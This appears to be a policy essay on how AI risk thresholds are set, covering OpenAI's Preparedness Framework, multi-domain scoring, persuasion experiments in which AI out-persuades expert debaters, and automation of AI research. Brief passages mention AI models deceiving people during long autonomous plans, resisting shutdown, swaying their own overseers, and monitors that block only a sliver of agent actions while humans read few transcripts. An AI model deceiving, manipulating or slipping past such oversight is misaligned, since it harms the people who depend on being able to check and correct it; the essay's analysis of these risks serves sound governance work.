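OpenAI writes the definitions, chooses the tests and decides whether a model has reached a level. Its leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without the group's agreement. A board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but this oversight is still internal to the company. Under the framework, OpenAI may also relax its safeguards in a category if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if the change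 doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and it remains more protective than the other developer.

Experts in the survey wanted several stakeholders to set thresholds, not companies or governments alone, and they saw conflicts of interest as a problem. OpenAI partly answered that concern in 2026 when it put Astra at Critical, accepted delays and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, none of which helped sales. But OpenAI also judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and outsiders have no formula for checking that decision. This objection is about who makes the decisions, and it would apply equally to a weighted score that OpenAI calculated for itself. A law could keep the separate levels and let a regulator decide.

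OpenAI's definitions are vague. What counts as "reasonably hardened" or "meaningful" help is a matter of opinion, although the automated tests behind these terms have preset scores. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared companies' cyber thresholds and found that many rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios, with weak links to evidence about real attacks. It calls for numerical thresholds, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* made a similar criticism of Anthropic's thresholds.

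Precautionary decisions make the line between levels even less clear. If a company treats a model as High because it can't rule the level out, the public record marks when the company became worried, not when the capability arrived, which matters to anyone using the levels to measure progress. The practice makes sense as protection, since applying safeguards a few months early usually does much less harm than applying them too late. A rule could make it explicit by requiring safeguards unless the developer can show that its model is below the threshold. OpenAI's decisions on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex would then be ordinary applications of the rule.

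### Moderate skills in several domains

Separate triggers can also miss a system that is fairly good at everything an attacker needs. Suppose a harmful project has three stages that require different skills, and a person without AI succeeds at each stage 20% of the time. If the stages are independent, the whole project succeeds 0.8% of the time. A generalist system that raises each stage to 50% raises the project's success rate to 12.5%. A specialist system that raises one stage to 95% and leaves the others at 20% raises it to only 3.8%. A rule with a 90% trigger for each skill would cover the specialist but miss the generalist, even though the project is more than three times as likely to succeed with the generalist as with the specialist.

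Real attacks do combine skills. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical ability who used an AI programming agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. The agent helped break into networks and write the ransom notes. But no demand exceeded $500,000, so the 17 victims could have paid at most $8.5 million in total. OpenAI's framework is meant for damage more than ten thousand times as large, so a case like this doesn't show that moderate skills can add up to a catastrophe on that scale.

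The framework only partly covers combinations of skills. OpenAI studies "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long plan without human direction, including deceiving people if the plan requires it. If a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked category, the company must also report on its safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself. This requirement would not apply to a model just below High in all three categories, however well it combined its skills.

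One remedy is to test the whole task. A model can complete AISI's 32-step attack only if it has every skill the attack requires, and the test doesn't depend on which domain each skill belongs to. But somebody has to think of the combination and build a test for it. Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events with a probability for each link. An analyst could use one to estimate how moderate improvements in persuasive writing and technical skill together change the chance of a successful attack. A network represents combinations much better than an average does, but many of its probabilities would be guesses at first.

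### METR's screen for general capability

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, offers a template that starts with breadth and still catches specialists. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for developers well behind the leading companies. Such a developer can skip the most expensive tests as long as its model meets three conditions:

- It scores below a set mark on every one of several general tests, such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming.
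- It scores well below leading models and human experts on cheap tests related to weapons, cyber offence and AI research.
- It has had no special training on biological or chemical data.

If the model fails any condition, the developer must test it thoroughly for named dangers and adopt the matching safeguards. The conditions aren't averaged, so meeting one doesn't make up for failing another. System B, the cyber specialist, would meet the first condition and fail the second. A protein model that can't read a written exam would fail the third, although METR notes that biological design tools may need more evaluation than the template provides.

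The general tests also help with the problem of combined skills, because a system with moderate ability in many domains would probably exceed at least one of the marks. But the thorough tests that follow cover named dangers, so the developer could still clear a system that is dangerous because of a combination not on the list. METR leaves room for additional hazards, and a developer could use it to test whole tasks that cross several domains.

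Under METR's rule, a developer must also adopt the safeguards or stop if it can't find reasonably strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The developer repeats the thorough tests at least every six months, and whenever a new model has four times the effective compute of the last one tested.

The template leaves the marks blank, and its reference scores come mostly from 2024 models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, scored 91% on the programming test HumanEval. If the marks were set below those scores, most new chatbots would now fail the general screen, so it would no longer save their developers much work. A developer could make the screen save work again by raising the general marks and leaving those for weapons and cyber offence unchanged. This would avoid the main drawback of the EU's relative standard.

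## Persuasion: a domain dropped, added and retested

METR's template and OpenAI's framework both use a list of named dangers, but the organizations that write such lists disagree about whether to include persuasion. OpenAI removed it in April 2025. By late September, the EU and Google DeepMind had each added a version of it to their lists.

### Three decisions in 2025

Persuasion was one of four categories in OpenAI's first framework, along with cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy. OpenAI dropped the category on 15 April 2025, when its recent models had already reached the "medium" level for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

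OpenAI gave two reasons for dropping persuasion. It believes many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, and it supports state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. It also judged that persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which counts only casualties and economic damage. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company instead relies on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse such as covert influence operations.

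These reasons don't fully explain the decision. In the same revision, OpenAI created a second list, called research categories, for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all its criteria. It put nuclear and radiological weapons on that list, but not persuasion. OpenAI promised to keep studying how persuasive its models are, but the framework no longer requires it to. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company seemed to be changing its approach, and might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

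By contrast, the EU listed harmful manipulation in its Code of Practice in July 2025. Under the AI Act, systemic risks can include foreseeable harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. A campaign that distorted an election could therefore qualify even if nobody died or lost money, though such a campaign would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

On 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation to its own framework, citing an "evidence-based" approach to emerging risks. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours in identified high stakes contexts". Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) describes the concern more loosely, as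 models so persuasive that they can change users' beliefs. The words about high stakes are important because a good newspaper can also change its readers' beliefs.

The level is still tentative, and Google DeepMind (2026) called it exploratory in March 2026. In the manipulation tests it describes, researchers measure people's attitudes, randomly assign them to a model that steers them or to a comparison without AI, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour again. They record both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the version of 17 April 2026 kept the level, alongside CBRN and cyber.

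The disagreement is partly about wording, because OpenAI dropped persuasion, which includes honest argument, while the EU and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation. But OpenAI could have narrowed its category to harmful manipulation instead of dropping it, so the main difference is which harms each organization counts.

### Debaters, canvassers and chatbots

In June 2026, researchers at AISI, the University of Oxford and two other universities published the most thorough comparison so far of human and AI persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered the design and main analyses of each experiment in advance.

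In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that argued for the proposal. Nobody told them which they were talking to. Afterward, they rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. They chose the topics they expected to argue best, and the best performer won £1,000. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

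| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | none | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 workers | 87 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | about 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
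| AI models | | | about 13 points |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The tool may have helped a little, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. No individual persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when a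 partner gave them false information.

If models persuade people mainly by recalling many facts and writing quickly, those skills also raise their scores in other domains, so a breadth measure with a separate persuasion domain would count them again. In that case, a developer could also limit the length and speed of replies in political conversations as a safeguard. Applying the same limit everywhere would make a chatbot much worse at ordinary work.

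The fourth experiment used real money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

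### From a conversation to large-scale harm

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked about Save the Children received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

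The decay gives OpenAI's decision some support after the fact. One of the company's criteria is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, and an opinion that drifts back within a year is neither. But some decisions made before the effect wears off can't be reversed, such as voting the day after being persuaded or sending money to a fraudster.

Large-scale harm also requires reach. Human persuaders would need about 233,000 hours to hold a million 14-minute conversations, which would cost £2.8 million at the £12 an hour paid to the ordinary online workers. An AI company could run all the conversations at once. It would be harder to find a million people willing to discuss policy with a stranger for a quarter of an hour without being paid, as the participants were. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that pieces of digital content differ much more in exposure than in persuasiveness.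 A mediocre persuader in an app with hundreds of millions of users could therefore have more influence than a brilliant one with few users.

A persuader who needs to convince only one person doesn't have this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI with bad aims might sway the people responsible for checking it. Their experiments don't test this, since the participants were members of the public with little at stake, and an auditor would presumably be more suspicious. Persuaders whom people already know and trust might also do better than the strangers in the study.

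The study is therefore good evidence for giving today's models a high score in persuasion, but weak evidence for weighting persuasion heavily, because donations of a few pence to a children's charity show little about how much damage the skill could do.

No framework appears to have changed because of the study. Google DeepMind had adopted the April version of its framework two months before the study came out. OpenAI still had no persuasion category when it rated GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

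### Weights from expected harm

The usual way to compare such different dangers is to multiply the probability of a harm by its severity. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management that *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites, advises organisations to rank risks by this product. For a domain i, let p be the chance that a system with a full score contributes to a disaster within a year, and h the damage if it does. The weight of the domain is its share of the total expected harm:

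wᵢ = pᵢhᵢ / (p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ)

Suppose a biosecurity specialist and an election specialist both use this formula. They agree on how much damage a disaster in each domain would do but disagree on how likely each disaster is. All the figures are invented.

| Domain | Biosecurity specialist | Weight | Election specialist | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1% × $4,000bn = $40bn | 0.40 | 0.5% × $4,000bn = $20bn | 0.20 |
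| Cyber offence | 30% × $100bn = $30bn | 0.30 | 25% × $100bn = $25bn | 0.25 |
| Persuasion | 10% × $100bn = $10bn | 0.10 | 40% × $100bn = $40bn | 0.40 |
| AI research | 2% × $1,000bn = $20bn | 0.20 | 1.5% × $1,000bn = $15bn | 0.15 |

A system scores 0.3 in biology, 0.9 in cyber offence, 0.8 in persuasion and 0.5 in AI research. Its weighted score is

- 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.57 with the biosecurity specialist's weights
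- 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.68 with the election specialist's weights.

With a cut-off of 0.6, the rule covers the system only if the election specialist sets the weights. The outcome depends on the disagreement about threats, since nobody disputes what the system can do.

A much smaller disagreement would be enough. If the biosecurity specialist changed only the estimated chance of a persuasion disaster, from 10% to 25%, the score would reach 0.6. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe may produce a very broad plausible range instead of a clear line, so a difference of two and a half times could easily be expected.

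The score also reaches 0.6 if the biosecurity specialist lowers the chance of a biological disaster from 1% to 0.75%. This is perverse, because a lower estimate of biological risk brings the system under the rule. Since the weights are shares, the lower estimate reduces biology's share, and the system's poor biology score pulls the average down less.

A designer who really has estimates in dollars can avoid this by not dividing by the total. The system's expected harm is then the sum of p × h × score over the four domains, which is $57 billion with the biosecurity specialist's original figures. Lowering the biological risk to 0.75% reduces it to $54 billion, and changing any of the other probabilities would likewise move it in the right direction. The cut-off would also be in dollars, which makes it a limit on risk of the kind that Koessler and colleagues discuss. This measure would still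 depend on the invented probabilities and assume that harm rises in proportion to a test score, which is doubtful.

### How far 272 experts agree

Real estimates could come from a panel. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which panel members see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years. For each risk in their field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

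| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

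These are the five most severe risks if governments and companies take no new measures. Their average severities are almost identical, so weights based on severity would be nearly equal. Weights based on the chance of catastrophe would differ more, but the panel's average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks is uncertain, with an interval from 15.1% to 27.5%, almost a factor of two. Individual experts differed more, and disagreed most about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

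The panel was also divided about what to worry about most. Each expert could name three top concerns, and random choices would have given each risk about 12.5% of the experts' votes. Weapons and cyberattacks received the most, with 26.8%. Disinformation and influence came third with 22.1%, slightly ahead of dangerous capabilities with 21.6%. The experts agreed to some extent, but nowhere near enough for a regulator to decide whether persuasion should have a weight of 0.1 or 0.4.

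The categories don't match the domains of a breadth measure either. A single category, weapons and cyberattacks, covers both biological weapons and hacking, so the results can't separate them. The experts never rated persuasion alone. It falls under the dangerous capabilities category, and it also plays a role in disinformation and fraud, which the experts rated separately. A regulator who wanted weights for biology, cyber offence, persuasion and AI research would have to commission a new survey.

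Even that survey might not give reliable probabilities. Its panelists were specialists in AI risk, and according to the study, experts in a field often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. If the specialists overestimated every risk by the same factor, the weights would stay the same, but a dollar limit on expected harm would be wrong by that factor.

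The answers also depend on what the experts assumed about policy. When they imagined practical and affordable safeguards, the chance of catastrophe fell from about 17% to 7% for competition and from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. The ratio of the weapons and cyberattack risk to the competition risk rose from about 1.3 to 1.7. A regulator would have to decide whether to base the weights on the risks before or after regulation.

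### Fixed weights, scheduled reviews and ranges

Threat assessments will keep changing, so a law also needs a rule for changing the weights. The simplest choice is to fix them in the statute, which lets developers plan a model a year ahead and prevents them from lobbying for a lower weight just before a release. But a legislature that had copied OpenAI's April 2025 list would have given persuasion a weight of zero, and couldn't have responded to the 2026 experiments without passing a new law.

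Scheduled reviews solve that problem, but a review can take place when only part of the evidence is available. A panel that reviewed the weights every July would have learned in July 2026 that AI beats champion debaters and raises more money than professionals, and it might well have raised persuasion's weight. Two months later, the follow-up showed that most of the effect on opinions doesn't last. Developers would have had to comply with the higher weight until July 2027. Reviews every six months, as Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest for their capability score, would shorten the delay, but more frequent reviews also make the rule less predictable.

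OpenAI reviews its categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information". This is flexible, but outsiders can't tell what counts as significant. A law could define this in advance, for example by requiring a review after any preregistered experiment in which AI outperforms human professionals and the effect is still detectable after several months. The effect on opinions in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues would barely pass this test, and the effect on donations would fail it.

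Changing the weights can also bring an unchanged model under the law. If a regulator replaced the biosecurity specialist's weights with the election specialist's, the score of the system in the example would rise from 0.57 to 0.68, perhaps long after its release. The law would have to specify whether new weights apply to models already released. Exempting those models is fairer to developers, but the developers of two equally capable systems could then have different duties because one system came out a month earlier.

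The regulator can show the specialists' disagreement by using a range of weights. Suppose it accepts any weight between the two specialists' figures for each domain, as long as the four weights add up to 1. The system's lowest possible score is then 0.565, with weights of 0.4 for biology, 0.25 for cyber offence, 0.15 for persuasion and 0.2 for AI research. Its highest is 0.685, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.15 in the same order. The system is a disputed case because the cut-off of 0.6 lies between these scores. The weights would not matter for a system that scored the same in every domain, such as 0.65, which is above the cut-off, or 0.55, which is below it.

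The regulator then has to decide what to do with disputed cases. It could cautiously cover all of them or leniently cover none, but either choice amounts to picking one end of the range. Sending them for closer testing seems better, with automatic duties reserved for systems that exceed the cut-off under every accepted set of weights. The main weakness is that the range can grow until nearly every system is disputed. Companies and campaigners would then argue about the limits of the range instead of the weights.

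Of these options, a range of weights, reviewed after specified kinds of evidence appear, looks best. It takes more work than a fixed formula because somebody has to examine the disputed systems, but it avoids committing to a single weight for persuasion when nobody knows whether 0.1 or 0.4 is right.

### Choosing the list

Separate triggers keep a disagreement about persuasion from affecting the other domains, because a regulator can drop the persuasion trigger without changing the ones for biology and cyber. Dropping persuasion from a weighted score, by contrast, changes every other domain's share. With the election specialist's weights, it would lower the example system's score from 0.68 to exactly 0.60. A cyber trigger at 0.85 would cover that system with or without a persuasion trigger, because the system scores 0.9 on cyber.

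Leaving a domain off a list of separate triggers has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use such triggers, but OpenAI leaves persuasion off its list and Google DeepMind includes it. The choice matters most for a specialized system. A fundraising chatbot that scored 0.95 in persuasion and 0.2 in everything else would never set off a trigger on OpenAI's list, but it might qualify for Google DeepMind's level if somebody used it where the stakes were high.

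Adding persuasion to the list requires choosing a cut-off. If the cut-off were the performance of expert humans in a text conversation, experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues that began in October 2025 suggest that leading chatbots had already passed it. The developer would then need a safeguard, and it's hard to think of a good one. A filter can refuse requests to break into a hospital's network, but a filter for persuasion would have to distinguish a charity's appeal from a swindler's, which may be worded in much the same way. This is a practical argument for OpenAI's view that many of the remedies lie outside the model.

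Written criteria for including a domain make the resulting list easier to challenge. A critic can take OpenAI's criteria one at a time and argue that persuasion meets them. The outcome still depends mostly on how harm is defined. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* includes persuasion and manipulation among its eight categories, and its definition of intolerable risk covers unwelcome changes in values and social norms as well as deaths and economic loss. Whether to count such changes is a political question, so a legislature is better placed to settle it than a company's safety team.

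A list can also have an intermediate status for domains like persuasion, where the skill is well established but the harm isn't. OpenAI's research categories already work this way. The company commits to studying how the harm might happen and developing better tests, and it can later move a category to the main list. If persuasion had been a research category since April 2025, OpenAI would have had a procedure for considering the new experiments, in which its Safety Advisory Group receives the results of a periodic review and decides whether they justify a change.

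## AI research as a trigger of its own

AI research is hard to weight for a different reason than persuasion, where people disagree about how much harm it does. Skill at AI research does little direct harm, but a developer can use it to build later systems that score higher in every domain, including biology and cyber offence. A weighted score measures one system at one time, so it leaves out any effect on later systems.

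### Why no fixed weight fits

An automated researcher could be as lopsided as System B, the cyber specialist, but excel at AI research instead of cyber offence. If every domain were weighted equally, the two would have the same total score. System B would remain a hacking tool, but a company could use the automated researcher to develop a system that scores 0.7 in every domain.

A heavier weight on AI research would raise the total, but nobody could say how heavy it should be, because that depends on how far ahead the regulator looks. Suppose a new model is identical to the last one except that its AI research score is 0.9 instead of 0.5, and that this doubles the yearly gain in the average score of later models, from 0.1 to 0.2. After one year, the latest models score 0.1 higher than they otherwise would have. For the new model's own total to rise by the same 0.1, AI research needs 25% of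 the weight (0.1 / 0.4). After two years the difference is 0.2, which requires a weight of 50%, and after three years it is 0.3, which requires 75%.

A regulator could do without a separate trigger for AI research and test later models for biology and cyber offence when they arrive, but only if testing keeps up. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, write that automating AI research and development could bring forward risks that would otherwise arise much later, and could leave people with less oversight of the work. In their most worrying scenario, jumps as large as the one Anthropic's Claude Mythos made in cybersecurity come every week or even every day. METR's template, which allows up to six months between thorough tests, would then be far too slow. A company might also use its newest models only internally, where a rule that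 applies at release wouldn't reach them.

Experts disagree about how much automated researchers would speed up progress. The research group Forethought argues in a 2025 report that, soon after the first such systems exist, companies could run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers today. Better software also needs no new factories, so progress could be especially fast. But Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling the inputs to research needn't double its pace, because two teams may discover the same thing and the second discovery adds little.

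### Measuring the pace of progress

A rule could measure how fast AI is improving and how much of that speed comes from AI itself, instead of giving AI research a weight. Anthropic uses such a test. According to SiliconANGLE, it thinks self-improvement may become a problem at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates".

The kind of progress the company measures matters a great deal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which means that developers need a third as much training compute to reach the same capability. Doubling that pace would mean a ninefold improvement each year. But training compute has also grown four- to fivefold a year. If capability depends on the product of the two, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling the pace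 of overall progress requires algorithms to improve about 40-fold a year, more than three times their old pace on a logarithmic scale. A company could therefore double the pace of its algorithmic research and still fall well short of doubling the pace of AI progress.

People can look at the same models and disagree about whether progress has sped up. Fist and colleagues report that Anthropic's benchmarking puts its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A measure of pace also lags, because nobody can confirm a sustained doubling until several faster generations of models exist.

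The pace of AI research also has to be measured for a company rather than a model. A bank that uses Claude to write software doesn't speed up AI research, but a developer with the same model and a large supply of chips might. A trigger based on pace would have to apply to the developer, and it could miss a rival that rented the model to do its own research.

### The three companies' levels

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all treat AI research as a danger in itself, but they measure different things. Google DeepMind's reason, quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), is that someone could misuse a model that accelerates AI progress to obtain or spread other powerful models unsafely. The table lists the levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, along with Anthropic's test.

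| Level | What would reach it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of progress | not reached in August 2026 |
| OpenAI, High | a model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| OpenAI, Critical | a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | not reached |
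| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past | not reached by Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | a model does all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | not reached by Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |

OpenAI's High level depends on how much a model helps the staff, rather than on the results of that help, which Anthropic's test considers. A model can make every engineer more productive while the company waits just as long for its experiments to finish, so GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating doesn't imply that OpenAI has doubled its research pace. Google DeepMind has one level for results and another for ability. However, its finding is for Gemini 3 Pro, and it has since released newer models.

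Anthropic's finding is close to the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in its August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic said it was less confident about this than before. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document, explains that the company's best task-based tests had saturated, so they could no longer measure how much the models were improving. In September, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling.

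An outside review shows how weak this kind of evidence can be. Anthropic's February 2026 report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest probability respondents could choose was "less than 50%". Five people initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and one never directly answered the question.

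METR accepted the conclusion but not the argument for it. It relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field. It also objected that ruling out full automation isn't enough, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. That is a good reason to prefer Anthropic's test of the pace of progress to a test of whether a model can replace a person.

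Anthropic uses AI research as an early proxy for automated research in other fields, assuming that AI research will be automated first. METR thinks this assumption is probably right but wants evidence for it. If it were wrong, a single trigger for AI research would give no warning of, say, automated weapons research.

### Claude's share of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic published a more regular measurement. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee it, and how compute is allocated. The first part, the R&D Automation Index, uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person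 supervises.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic drew the figures from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work.

The rise is striking, but Claude's share of the work doesn't directly measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Doubling the speed this way alone would require a share of 50%. The true speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, if Claude leads many tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

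The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is also a poor trigger for a legal duty. At least 64% of the work falls just below it, and whether a person directs a task closely or only supervises it depends partly on how the task is described. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. If Claude overrates its own contribution, the index will be too high, and a newer Claude might rate the same records differently. Independent raters could check Claude's ratings fairly cheaply on a sample.

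A measure of pace would miss the danger that people review too little of what AI agents do, which could become a problem at any pace of progress. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action beforehand, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things, so these figures don't establish that the oversight works, but they do show that people now read very little of what the agents do.

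### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Better tools might double a company's pace of AI research once, after which the pace would hold steady. Or each improvement might make the next one come faster. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, call the second case self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

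Their model follows a loop. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to the research effort, which produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

r × e × c > 1

where

- r is the return to research, which they estimate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort
- e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks
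- c is how strongly that index responds to better algorithms.

They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set c at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. The condition then holds if e is more than 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are one point apart, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make research more than about 15% more productive to meet the condition.

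To estimate the actual value of e, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with a Claude model from February 2025 that scored 16 points lower. Studies at the time found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three terms about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be about 4% per point.

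The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year across all of AI development. If research effort still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the paper assumes, r is lower and the threshold is higher. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough and expect e to rise as models become more useful, so a self-sustaining acceleration could still begin soon.

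An acceleration in AI progress might not last. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, the total would fall by only half. Efficiency would double and then stall until AI could improve the other process. A trigger based on only a few months of data could be set off by such a temporary gain, which is a reason to require a sustained increase.

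The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become excellent at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, without improving much at messier work. Cyber offence would probably benefit, since a program can test whether an attack succeeded, but laboratory biology might not. The multiplier would then be much larger in some domains than in others, and a regulator would still need to test each domain.

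### A letter and a proposal for thresholds

In July 2026, employees of the companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists. The number of signatories later passed 1,300. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that they are asking for preparation and not for a slowdown now. The letter also sets no threshold.

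In an August 2026 proposal for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Fist and colleagues tried to make the request more definite. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would work with companies and outside experts to decide which kinds of automated research are too risky. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute away from that research. Those resources could go towards spreading existing AI more widely, or towards making models safer and society more resilient. Fist and colleagues don't think today's level of automation justifies such a step, and they note that progress under their plan could still be much faster than it is now.

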